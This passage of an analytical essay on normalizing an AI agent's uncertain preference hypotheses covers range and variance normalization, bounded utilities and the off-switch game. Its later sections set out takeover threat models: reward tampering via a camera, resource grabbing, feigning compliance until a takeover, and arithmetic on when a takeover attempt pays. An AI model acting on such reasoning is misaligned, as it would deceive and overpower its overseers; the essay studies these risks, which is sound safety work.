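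The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest gap on any single option, the same reasoning supports range normalization. If it is the sum of the gaps, the reasoning supports a third method, based on the average distance from the median option. The three philosophers prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that geometry alone isn't enough to justify choosing one measure over the others.

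They add an argument from voting power, the chance that one extra vote changes the outcome of an election. They consider an agent that doesn't yet know how its credence will be spread over theories, and add a little credence to one theory. If equal say means an equal chance that this addition changes the decision, theories must have the same average difference between pairs of options. If equal say also counts how much better the new decision is according to the theory, theories must have the same variance. They tentatively prefer variance normalization because it is the only method that both arguments support.

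Variance normalization sets no fixed top or bottom, which is a serious drawback for an agent that needs protection from unlikely hypotheses. With n equally weighted options, two of them can differ by up to √(2n) standard deviations under a single hypothesis, which is 2.8 for four options and 200 for 20,000. In the 20,000-option case, a hypothesis with credence 0.001 could shift a comparison by 0.2, whereas range normalization would limit the shift to 0.001. The voting-power argument is about equalizing each hypothesis's average influence over many decisions, but a hypothesis with modest average influence can still outweigh the others in the one decision where it predicts something extreme.

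### The case for the range

Range normalization also has support from economics. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adds up the results. In 1999 Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from weakened versions of the axioms that Kenneth Arrow had shown no voting system could fully satisfy. Under one of their axioms, if everyone regards an option as equivalent to some lottery over the others, removing it must not change how society ranks what remains.

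Variance normalization can fail even a simple test of this kind. Suppose the agent in the archive has two commands that both wipe everything, and lists them as separate options. Under the tidiness hypothesis the scores are now 10, 8, 6, 0 and 0, and the standard deviation rises from 3.74 to 4.12. The agent's weighted totals for deleting and asking swap order, so it now asks first. Adding a copy of an option it would never take has changed its decision. Range normalization is unaffected, because a copy adds no new maximum or minimum.

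*Intertheoretic utility comparison* identifies a related problem with irrelevant details. Suppose an agent will face situation A or B with equal probability, and will learn which before it acts. Under one hypothesis only what happens in A matters, and under the other only what happens in B matters. In B, a document may be in black or blue ink, which makes no difference under either hypothesis, but the agent can still plan a separate action for each colour. If its options are complete plans, a randomly chosen plan now averages over two actions in B, so the standard deviation under the second hypothesis falls by a factor of 1.41. Variance normalization then scales that hypothesis up by the same factor. An agent can never list every irrelevant detail, so the weights it gives the hypotheses would depend on which details it happened to distinguish.

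Range normalization passes all of these tests, and the post concludes that this method, though the crudest, has the best formal properties. Its weakness, as Sophie's case shows, is that it uses only the highest and lowest scores under each hypothesis, however many options lie between them.

### One decision or all decisions

The tables so far rescale the hypotheses within a single decision, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call narrow normalization. Their alternative, broad normalization, averages the range or variance over all the decisions the agent might face, weighting each by its probability.

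Narrow normalization can send an agent in circles. They prove this with three theories, R, S and T, and three options:

| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, any narrow method that uses such statistics gives every theory the same gap between them, so the method picks the option whose supporting theories have more total credence. Theories R and T, with a combined credence of 0.7, favour B over A. Theories R and S, also with 0.7, favour C over B. Theories S and T, with 0.6, favour A over C. The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If it would pay a small fee for each improvement, it could trade A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up with its original option and less money.

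Scaling each theory once, over all three options, removes the cycle. The totals are then 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.55 for C, whichever pair is available.

The second advantage of the broad method is that it lets the stakes vary from one decision to the next. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant. Narrow normalization erases this difference because it gives every theory its full influence in every decision. An agent choosing between two nearly identical filing schemes would give each hypothesis as much weight as in a decision that determined whether the archive survived.

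The broad method is harder to use because, to score one option, the agent needs to know roughly where that option falls among all the options it could ever face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this difficulty because they want a standard of correctness, not a procedure that people can follow. An AI agent needs a procedure, so its designer can't set the difficulty aside as easily.

The agent must also choose when to fix the scale. If it updates the probabilities of future decisions as it learns, the weights of its hypotheses change, and it may make choices it can predict it will regret. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore propose using the probabilities it had before any evidence. But a scale fixed early can become badly outdated. A commenter on *best utility normalisation method to date* imagines someone who balances total utilitarianism against other views while unsure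 how large the universe is. The total view dominates almost completely if the universe turns out to be much larger than expected, and loses nearly all its influence if it turns out to be much smaller.

### When the stakes really do differ

Broad normalization partly answers the objection that some hypotheses involve higher stakes. It allows a hypothesis to count as high-stakes in some decisions, but not as higher-stakes than its rivals across all decisions taken together.

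How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of normalization. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three possible aims: to describe how theories truly compare, to depart deliberately from the true comparison so that a few high-stakes theories don't control everything, or to supply a common scale where no true comparison exists. The objection is strongest against the first aim. It has little force against the third, because normalization can't distort the theories' relative stakes if there is no fact about what those stakes are.

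In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say that the right procedure depends on what information is available. By default, they maximize the expected strength of moral reasons, but they depart from this where that expectation is not well defined. Ecoffet and Lehman divide the problem similarly. They recommend first merging all theories that share a common unit into one, using an ordinary weighted sum, and then normalizing only what is left.

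Preference hypotheses about a living overseer are often easier to compare than moral theories, because the overseer can answer questions. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking people what should be done under uncertainty and inferring the common scale from their answers. In the original archive example, the overseers might say that the agent should start asking once there is a one in a thousand chance that the files are irreplaceable. At that point the expected nuisance of asking, 0.999 × 0.1, equals the expected loss from deleting, 0.001 times the size of the loss. Losing irreplaceable files must then be about 100 times as bad as leaving the task undone. This is far below the million in the original scores and far above the 1 that range normalization would assign.

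A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes comparing theories by giving a dollar the same value under each one. This bases the scale on ordinary decisions rather than remote extremes, but it fails for a theory on which dollars hardly matter. It can also create a feedback loop. If spending has diminishing returns, cutting the money spent on one theory's goals makes each remaining dollar more valuable by that theory's standard. Normalization then reduces the theory's weight, so the agent spends even less on it, until the theory receives nothing. The commenter still considers the approach sensible for learning what people value.

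### How one extreme outcome flattens a scale

Suppose the designer of the archive agent realizes that wiping the archive would also destroy the backups, and lowers its score under the tidiness hypothesis from 0 to −990. No other score changes. After range normalization, the hypothesis looks like this:

| Tidiness hypothesis | Delete old files | Ask first | Leave everything | Wipe the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
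| Wiping scores 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wiping scores −990 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0 |

The three sensible options now have almost the same score. The gap between deleting and asking has fallen from 0.2 to 0.002, so the agent deletes the files only if its credence in the tidiness hypothesis exceeds 99.8%, up from 83%. The agent was never likely to wipe the archive, but correcting the score for that option means that the permission hypothesis now determines nearly every ordinary decision.

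The hypothesis lost influence because it became more accurate about a catastrophe. Under the permission hypothesis, nothing is worse than an ordinary violation, so a small infraction still carries a penalty equal to the full range of the scale. The commenter who proposed the dollar standard objects to range normalization because it lets highly remote possibilities determine behaviour and gives overwhelming weight to theories on which nothing very bad can happen.

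A reply in the same discussion is that the range should cover the expected results of policies the agent could follow, not the worst outcome anyone can conceive. A building fire that the agent cannot cause or prevent would then not stretch the scale. But the set of available policies grows with the agent's abilities. If an upgrade gives the archive agent access to the company's payment system, it can do far more harm under any hypothesis that gives weight to money, and those hypotheses lose influence over how it handles files.

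Variance normalization can offer protection when it gives improbable options little weight. An option with weight w at a distance D from all the others adds about wD² to the variance. At a distance of 1,000 and a weight of one in a million, it adds only 1, but it stretches the range to at least 1,000. With four equally weighted options, variance normalization offers almost no protection, and the altered score for wiping the archive raises the required credence to about 99.8% there too.

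Variance depends on squared distance from the mean, so sufficiently extreme outcomes shrink the differences between ordinary options on the normalized scale, even when those outcomes are very unlikely. If half of all options are lies, then under variance normalization Sophie should save her family only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below about 200 lives. This requires options with ten billion lives at stake to have a combined probability below roughly 4 in 10^16. The method gives the intuitive answer only if the probabilities of extreme options fall off fast enough, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities with any confidence.

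### Voting in the trolley problem

Ecoffet and Lehman compared two methods meant to give each ethical theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the size of its rewards. They did not use range normalization. They tested the methods in gridworlds, simulated environments made of squares, where a runaway trolley is heading towards X people and the agent can flip a switch to send it towards one bystander instead. Under their version of utilitarianism, every harm counts equally, while under their version of deontology, a rule-based view, only harms the agent itself causes count.

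In Nash voting, a separately trained sub-agent represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to use over an episode. At each step the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted vote. Variance voting involves no strategy. The agent learns Q(s, a), the total future reward that each theory predicts for action a in situation s, given the compromise policy the agent follows. For each theory, it subtracts the average Q over actions and divides by the theory's standard deviation. It then adds up the results, weighted by credence. The variance is an average over the situations the agent encounters, so the method resembles broad normalization.

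Nash voting ignored the stakes in the basic trolley problem. Each sub-agent's best strategy was to spend its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence won whether X was 2 or 10. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, and the stakes of the second weren't known in advance, the sub-agents saved some votes and became partly sensitive to the stakes. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even in the basic problem. As X grew, the agent flipped the switch at lower levels of credence in utilitarianism.

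In the next experiment, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. The utilitarian scores were −1, −2 and −X, in that order, and the deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley was a compromise, since neither theory ranked it first and, once X exceeded 2, neither ranked it last. Nash voting practically never chose it, because the theory with more credence could always secure its top-ranked option. Variance voting chose it whenever the credences were fairly close. Range normalization would do the same. With X = 10 and equal credences, the diversion scores 0.82 on average and the other two options score 0.5 each.

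The last experiment added a "doomsday" option that harms a very large number of people to the basic problem. The agent never chose it, because it is the worst option under both theories. Under variance voting, however, adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch. Nash voting was unaffected, because the sub-agents didn't need to use votes against an option that none of them supported.

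The same thing happens with range normalization. With X = 5, the scores are as follows:

| | Flip the switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, original | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontology, original | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| Utilitarianism, range-normalized | 1 | 0.987 | 0 |
| Deontology, range-normalized | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Without the doomsday option, each theory has a gap of 1 between the two remaining actions, so the agent flips the switch if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 50%. Adding doomsday shrinks the utilitarian gap to 4/299, or about 0.013, but the deontological gap only to 0.1. The threshold then rises to about 88%, or about 89% with variance normalization within this one decision. An agent with 70% credence in utilitarianism would therefore flip the switch and save four more people if doomsday were impossible, but would not flip it if doomsday were merely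 available.

### Who fixes the list

The result depends heavily on the two doomsday scores, although the agent will never bring about doomsday. If the deontological score for doomsday were −100 instead of −10, the required credence in utilitarianism would fall from 88% to 43%. If the utilitarian score were −3,000,000 instead of −300, the required credence would rise to about 99.999%. Evidence about how people want the agent to deal with trolleys would hardly help to choose between these scores.

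Whoever lists the possible outcomes therefore has some control over every weight. An agent that makes its own list can change its priorities just by thinking of a new disaster. Someone who wants a hypothesis to lose influence can add an outcome that is appalling under that hypothesis and only mildly bad under the others. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that methods that enumerate all possible actions are often impractical or open to this kind of manipulation, and suggests that a variance estimated from samples would be easier to use. Sampling makes a single invented option less likely to enter the calculation, but the result still depends on the distribution sampled.

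Ecoffet and Lehman note that a designer could delete doomsday from the list, because both theories rank it last. They see no obvious way to extend this to harder cases, such as an option that is second-worst under one theory and worst under another but still has no chance of winning.

*best utility normalisation method to date* proposes a more general remedy, based on an agent that picks one hypothesis at random, according to its credences, and then does whatever is best under it. The unit for each hypothesis is the difference between the best result under that hypothesis and the average result of this random procedure. Doomsday does not affect the units, because it is not the best option under any hypothesis, and utilitarianism again needs only 50% credence. Duplicate options do not affect the units either.

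The drawback is that this method counts credence twice. The random procedure often picks the option that a likely hypothesis favours, which makes that hypothesis's unit small and its normalized scores large. The agent then multiplies those scores by the same high credence. If two hypotheses have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 and each favours a different one of two options, their influence is in the ratio 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. A group of similar hypotheses gains influence in the same way, so the result depends on how finely the agent divides its guesses.

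A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* suggests the simpler method of ignoring the tails and setting the 5th percentile of scores to 0 and the 95th to 1. One doomsday among a hundred options would then leave the scale almost unchanged. But the doomsday would score far below 0, and an equally extreme benefit would score far above 1, so the scores would no longer be bounded. The commenter expects that extreme options would then decide between the hypotheses, in favor of whichever hypothesis assigns the largest number.

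## When the likely hypotheses are nearly satisfied

A hypothesis is saturated when its score is so close to the top of its scale that further improvements hardly raise it. A hypothesis's influence on a choice is its credence times the difference the action makes to its score. When that difference is close to zero, even a hypothesis with a credence of 0.999 has almost no influence, and an unlikely hypothesis that is far from satisfied can outweigh it.

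Carl Shulman pointed this out in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008). Another commenter had argued that if an agent's utility can't exceed 1,000, a one-in-a-million possibility is never worth more than 0.001, so the agent will ignore it. Shulman replied with the utility function U = 1 − 1/X, where X is the number of cheesecakes in existence. Several theories in physics and philosophy imply a universe so large that X is already enormous, in which case nothing the agent does noticeably changes U. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that no cheesecakes exist and that the agent could create some by exotic means, pursuing that chance raises expected utility by about one-millionth, far more than any ordinary action does.

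For example, suppose a trillion cheesecakes exist on the likely view and only one on the unlikely view. Adding one cheesecake to X raises U by 1/(X(X + 1)).

| | Likely view | Unlikely view |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| Cheesecakes that exist | 10^12 | 1 |
| Gain in U from one more | 10^-24 | 0.5 |
| **Gain weighted by credence** | **10^-24** | **5 × 10^-7** |

If the agent can choose between an action that works only if the likely view is true and one that works only if the unlikely view is true, it picks the second, and would do so at any credence in the unlikely view above about 2 × 10^-24. A bigger bakery wouldn't change this, because all the cheesecakes anyone could add to the first trillion are worth only 10^-12 in total.

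The loss under the likely view is still capped at p/(1 − p), and is far smaller than that. But when the options all score near the top of the scale under the likely view, none can outscore the others by enough to stop the unlikely view from affecting the choice.

A commenter called steven answered that some bounded functions avoid the effect. If the agent discounts the future exponentially, a cheesecake baked in a given year has the same value however many others exist. The total is still bounded if there is a limit to how many can be baked each year. But distant benefits then hardly count. At a discount of 1% a year, a cheesecake baked 500 years from now is worth less than a hundredth of one baked today.

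The commenter whom Shulman answered suggested that human utility has a maximum that people can actually reach, which would make saturation complete. If utility stops rising at 1,000 cheesecakes and a trillion exist, another one adds exactly zero, and the agent could destroy 999 billion of them without any loss on its scale.

### Lingering doubt

Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, "Lingering doubt", in which everyone lives in a utopia. Historians have fairly good evidence that the past was just as good, but they can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

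If value has an upper limit, the second policy can have the higher expected value. Suppose the chance that the records are false is one in ten thousand. If they are accurate, the world is already close to the limit, and helping everyone adds perhaps 10^-9. If they are false, the world as a whole is mediocre, and helping a few people adds perhaps 10^-4. The second policy's expected value is then about 10^-8, ten times that of the first.

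Beckstead and Thomas find this verdict strange, because a benefit to everyone alive should matter significantly. The case also weakens one of the main attractions of a bound, that it seems to stop people from pursuing very unlikely payoffs.

### Dependence on distant facts

The same flattening makes choices depend on things the agent can't affect. If wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the value of the world may already be near its limit. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have only trivial value.

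Their more general argument applies even if nobody knows what the distant galaxies contain. To put numbers on it, let the value of N lives be N/(N + 1), which is 0 for no lives and approaches 1. There is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 10^13 people, and the agent can't influence whether it does. The agent can create lives in its own galaxy in one of two ways:

| Total lives in both galaxies | Distant galaxy full (probability 0.5) | Distant galaxy empty, rare event occurs (probability 10^-13) | Distant galaxy empty, no rare event |
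|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10^13 | 10^13 | 0 |
| Even chance | 10^13 + 10^25 | 0 | 0 |

The even chance creates a trillion times as many lives as the long shot, with a probability five trillion times as high. But it creates them only when the distant galaxy is full, and then they raise the value by only 10^-13, so its expected gain is half that, or 5 × 10^-14. The long shot creates its lives where there are no others, so its expected gain is 10^-13, twice as much. If the distant galaxy were certainly empty and each option kept the same chance of creating its lives, the even chance would be worth 0.5, far more than the long shot.

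Wilkinson (2020) makes a related objection in *In defense of fanaticism*. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let the ranking of gambles depend on remote events that the choice doesn't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This would violate what *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* calls background independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when the same outcome is added to both. The summary points out that Wilkinson's argument assumes that outcomes with a higher total value are better.

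The function N/(N + 1) violates background independence. If nobody else exists, one life for certain scores 0.5, and a 50% chance of ten lives scores 0.45. If 100 other people exist, the gamble scores higher, at 0.9905 compared with 0.9902. Before choosing, an agent with this function would need to know how many people had ever lived.

Some bounded functions do better. If the value of N lives is 1 − e^(−N/k), where k is a constant, adding the same number of people to every outcome shrinks all the differences by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. This answers the objection about ancient Egypt when the agent's uncertainty about the past has nothing to do with its options. It doesn't help in "Lingering doubt", where one policy works only if the past was good and the other only if it was bad. The differences then shrink by different factors, so the policy that works only if the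 past was good still looks trivial.

### Counting only the difference an action makes

Another reply is that the agent should score only the difference it makes, rather than the state of the world as a whole. Ancient Egypt then no longer affects the score, because it is the same whatever the agent does. The agent has to take the difference first and then apply the bounded function to it. If it applies the function to whole outcomes and subtracts afterwards, its ranking is the same as before.

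An agent that does this afresh for each action can keep returning to where it started. Suppose an agent manages its overseers' money and caps the gain or loss from any single action at $100. A lottery ticket costs $1 and has a 10% chance of paying $20, and all the tickets carry the same number, so they win or lose together. Buying one gives a 10% chance of gaining $19 and a 90% chance of losing $1, for an expected gain of $1. Each additional ticket makes the same difference, so the agent keeps buying until it has 100.

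The seller then offers to take back all 100 tickets for $99. Compared with keeping them, selling gains $99 if they would have lost and gives up $1,901 if they would have won. The cap reduces the $1,901 to $100, so the expected gain from selling is 0.9 × $99 − 0.1 × $100, or $79.10, and the agent sells. It now has no tickets and $1 less than it started with, and the seller can repeat the process. Without the cap, the agent would have kept the tickets, which were worth $200 on average.

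The agent could avoid the cycle by measuring everything against one fixed baseline, such as what would have happened if its overseers had never switched it on. Its preferences would then be consistent, but after years of useful work it would be near the top of its scale, and further work would count for little. Beckstead and Thomas cite a 2022 paper by Greaves and colleagues for other objections to counting only the difference. They say these objections apply to every view that avoids fanaticism by timidity, which means sometimes refusing to accept a tiny drop in a payoff's probability, however much larger the payoff would become.

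### What an agent does with leftover effort

An agent serving overseers can reach the top of its scale just by doing its job. Suppose the archive agent has credence 0.999 that its overseers want 10,000 documents sorted, in which case its score is the fraction it has sorted. It has credence 0.001 that they want the documents published on the company's website, in which case its score is the fraction published. It can sort or publish 2,000 documents an hour.

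At first, an hour of sorting is worth 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.2, and an hour of publishing is worth 0.0002, so the agent sorts. When only one document is left, sorting it adds 0.0001 and publishing still adds 0.0002, so the agent leaves the last document and starts publishing. If it refitted the scale to the two available options, as narrow normalization does, it would sort the last document before publishing. After that, all remaining options would have equal value under the sorting hypothesis, so the agent would start publishing anyway.

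This could be harmless if the remote guess were about something like the colour of the folders. But publishing confidential documents could do serious damage, and the likely hypothesis doesn't penalize it because it scores only sorting. If that hypothesis subtracted only slightly more than about 0.0002 for publishing 2,000 documents without being asked, the agent would stop when it had finished sorting. However, someone has to think of that penalty and include it in the hypothesis.

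Other remote guesses may also restrain the agent. If it has credence 0.002 that the overseers want the documents kept secret, and that hypothesis is equally sensitive to each publication, it won't publish. A nearly finished agent's next action therefore depends on the balance of its credences among remote guesses, about which it usually has the least evidence.

### Buying extra certainty

Effort may not end even if the agent has only one preference hypothesis and its goal has a clear limit. The reading guide *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014) summarizes an argument for this from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the example, an AI's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it can always become a little more certain that there are ten, and it values that added certainty more than stopping. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which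 the AI turns most available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, at humanity's expense.

Suppose that having ten paperclips scores 1 and anything else scores 0. After one count, the chance of a mistake is one in a thousand, so the expected score is 0.999. A second count reduces the chance of a mistake to one in a million and adds 0.000999 to the expected score. A third adds less than 0.000001. The bound makes each further gain tiny, but a maximizer will keep counting as long as another count raises its expected score at all.

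A penalty for effort would end the counting. If each count lowered the score by 0.00001, a second count would be worthwhile but a third wouldn't. A deadline also helps. If the score depends only on how many paperclips exist at six o'clock, nothing the agent does after six can change it, though before six it could still use every resource it can reach. Grace similarly suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. Designers could also let the agent stop at a set level of confidence, as a satisficer does.

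A commenter on the guide proposes telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. The commenter argues that if the AI can't understand the second part, there is no reason to think it can understand the first. That is a fair point about language, but the designer still has to turn "without disturbing the world" into a score, and counting paperclips is much easier than measuring disturbance.

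### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne developed this argument in more detail in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains it with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward.

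Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it rejects the box hypothesis and tries to maximize the number the camera sees. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans. People would have to compete with it for all the usable energy on Earth.

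The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. It can find a cheap test.
5. It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
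6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for that power.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives the example that such an agent would raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10^-6 to 1 − 10^-7 if it could. He adds that people feel that using energy is a downside, but that it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent.

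### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a system trained with rewards need not pursue reward, and may instead acquire habits or goals that happened to earn reward during training. Cohen answers that such habits or goals can be enough for narrow tasks, but not for an agent that must learn new tasks as it goes. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what earns reward and then pursue it. This shows that such an agent must reason about reward in each game, but not whether it would treat the camera as part of the game. The contrastive-belief experiments on o3 are some evidence that reinforcement learning can increase a grader's influence on a model, but siding with a grader on coding tasks is much less extreme than seizing power to protect a reward signal.

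Cohen gives cases in which the premises fail. For an agent that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving Earth and a computer that simulates the game, so the agent would never test the second. An agent that cares about only its next five rewards wouldn't test a hypothesis it considered a billion times less likely than the alternative. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the premise about rational planning, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

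Luca, one of Cohen's two interviewers, suggests putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that if people sent that signal with a button, a slightly more complicated camera hypothesis would still fit: reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Repeated corrections might eventually make that hypothesis so complicated that the agent disregards it, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

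Fin, the other interviewer, asks why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code to give itself the maximum reward, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that changing the code wouldn't raise the number the camera records, and that an agent that only hacked itself would expect humans to shut it down the next day. Luca compares self-modification to doing brain surgery on yourself, and Cohen agrees that the danger is making a mistake. Fin finds the comparison weak, since changing a line of code probably takes less skill than a global takeover. Even if Fin is right, the agent would still have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

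*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere prospect of controlling the reward would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people. The agent could expect so much more reward after a takeover that, until then, it might pursue its assigned reward only to avoid suspicion.

A bound weakens this incentive because it limits how much more reward there is to gain. Suppose an agent expects to collect a fraction h of the greatest possible total reward if it behaves as intended. If it attempts a takeover, it gets the whole total with probability s and nothing otherwise. The attempt has a higher expected reward only if s is greater than h. An agent that expects 90% of the maximum would need a takeover plan with more than a 90% chance of success, and one that expects all but a millionth would need a plan with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure.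 With unbounded rewards, a 1% chance of success would be enough if the reward for succeeding were large enough.

The protection depends on how long the agent expects to keep receiving reward. If it values rewards over the next hundred years equally but expects its overseers to replace it after one year, good behaviour can earn it at most 1% of the maximum. A takeover attempt with a 2% chance of success would be worth at least twice as much, even though no single reward can exceed 1.

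## When the unlikely hypothesis is right

The p/(1 − p) guarantee limits what the overseers can lose when an unlikely hypothesis is false, but when the hypothesis is true, the bound limits only the loss as measured on the agent's scale. Suppose the original scores in the archive example correctly measure the stakes, and an agent with rescaled scores tidies a thousand such archives, deleting the old files in all of them without asking. In about 999, the files are clutter, and not asking saves the overseers a nuisance worth 0.1 each time. In the other, the files are irreplaceable, and the overseers lose 1,000,000. Compared with always asking, the agent does about 99 better on its own scale but about 999,900 worse on the overseers' scale.

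If one unit on the bounded scale stands for a real loss of L, ignoring a hypothesis with credence p can cause the overseers an average loss of pL, and the scale does not limit L. The agent's choices depend only on credence multiplied by differences in score, so rescaling hypothesis 2 has the same effect as keeping its original scores and cutting its credence from one in a thousand to about one in a billion.

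### Below the floor

Rescaling at least keeps outcomes in the right order under each hypothesis. If the designer instead sets a fixed floor and raises every lower score to it, all outcomes at or below the floor get the same score, and the agent loses no additional reward for the worse ones.

Suppose the floor is −1, and losing one irreplaceable file scores −1. The agent has damaged such a file by mistake. If it does nothing, the file is lost and the score is −1. It could instead run a repair program that has a 1% chance of saving the file and a 99% chance of destroying a million others like it. The repair's expected score is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 0 = −0.99, so the agent runs it, even though doing so destroys about 990,000 files on average. It would do the same if the chance of success were one in a billion.

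A smooth floor delays this behaviour. Suppose a loss of x scores −(1 − e^(−x/k)), where k is a constant. A certain loss of k then scores −0.63, and the agent prefers it to a gamble with a 99% chance of a loss a million times larger. The agent accepts the gamble once the certain loss exceeds about 4.6k.

Beckstead and Thomas call the underlying attitude negative timidity and show that an agent that maximizes expected value has it exactly when value has a lower limit. They associate it with extreme risk-seeking among very bad outcomes, which they find especially implausible. Extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad, even if extra happy years eventually add little. An agent whose value reaches its lower limit at 1,000 years of suffering prefers a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years of suffering to a 99.7% chance of 1,000.

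Removing the floor also causes problems. An agent with no lower limit on reward would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more. It would also give in to threats like the one in *Pascal's Mugging*. A designer could instead set the floor at the worst outcome anyone can think of, but this shrinks the differences between ordinary options, as happened when wiping the archive scored −990.

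### What an answer is worth

The agent could avoid many of these losses by asking first, but a bound also weakens its reason to ask. Suppose the agent gives an unlikely hypothesis credence p, and the overseers can tell it for certain whether that hypothesis is true. Without asking, the agent could take the option that is best under the remaining hypotheses. The answer improves on this only if the unlikely hypothesis is true, and on a 0-to-1 scale the improvement is then at most 1. So asking raises the agent's expected reward by at most p.

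In the archive, suppose the agent must choose between deleting the files and leaving them, and can first buy an answer:

| | Original scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected score without an answer | 0 (leave) | 0.999 (delete) |
| Expected score with an answer | 0.999 | 1 |
| **Most the agent would pay** | **0.999** | **0.001** |

The unbounded agent's offer is for the chance to finish the task safely, since it can avoid the catastrophe without offering anything, by leaving the files alone. If each agent's credence in hypothesis 2 fell to one in a million, the unbounded agent would still offer almost 1, while the rescaled agent would offer a millionth.

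The agent doesn't ask if asking costs more than this limit, as the nuisance of 0.1 did in the original example.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the value of an answer in their off-switch game. Let U be the utility of the robot's plan to the human, with being switched off fixed at 0. If the human always blocks harmful plans and allows good ones, the robot's gain from waiting for a decision, compared with its best alternative, is

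Δ = min(P(U > 0) × average gain, P(U < 0) × average loss),

where the averages cover only the cases in which the plan is good or harmful, respectively. With the archive's original scores, Δ is the smaller of 0.999 and 1,000. With the rescaled scores, measured from leaving the files, it is the smaller of 0.999 and 0.001. These are the same two values as in the table.

The game needs no exchange rate between hypotheses because the robot is uncertain about only one number, U, measured in the human's own units. In the paper's illustrations, the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with no upper or lower limit, and the incentive to wait, Δ, grows as the curve widens. With a mean of 1, Δ is about 0.08 for a standard deviation of 1 and about 3.5 for a standard deviation of 10. If U had to lie between −1 and 1, Δ could be at most 0.5, and only if the robot gave −1 and 1 a 50% chance each.

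*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI agents that act on a person's behalf, draws on the game to argue that such agents should stay uncertain about the person's preferences and preserve ways for the person to correct or stop them.

Overseers also make mistakes, and if they answer wrongly 1% of the time whatever the stakes, neither archive agent asks. The unbounded agent leaves the files because a mistaken approval would be too harmful, and the rescaled agent deletes them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. In their model, a human allows a plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the plan's score and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 0.2, the overseers wrongly block a useful deletion about 0.7% of the time and practically never approve one that scores −1,000,000, so the unbounded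 agent asks. If the rescaled agent also uses its own scores to predict the overseers' behaviour, it expects them to approve the catastrophic deletion 0.7% of the time, as though they cared no more about losing the files than about clutter. It therefore deletes the files without asking.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that the original result requires human feedback to be free. They keep that assumption but let the human and the AI know different things. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely:

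| | Old-system code | New-system code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system running | +3 | −5 |
| New system running | −1 | +5 |

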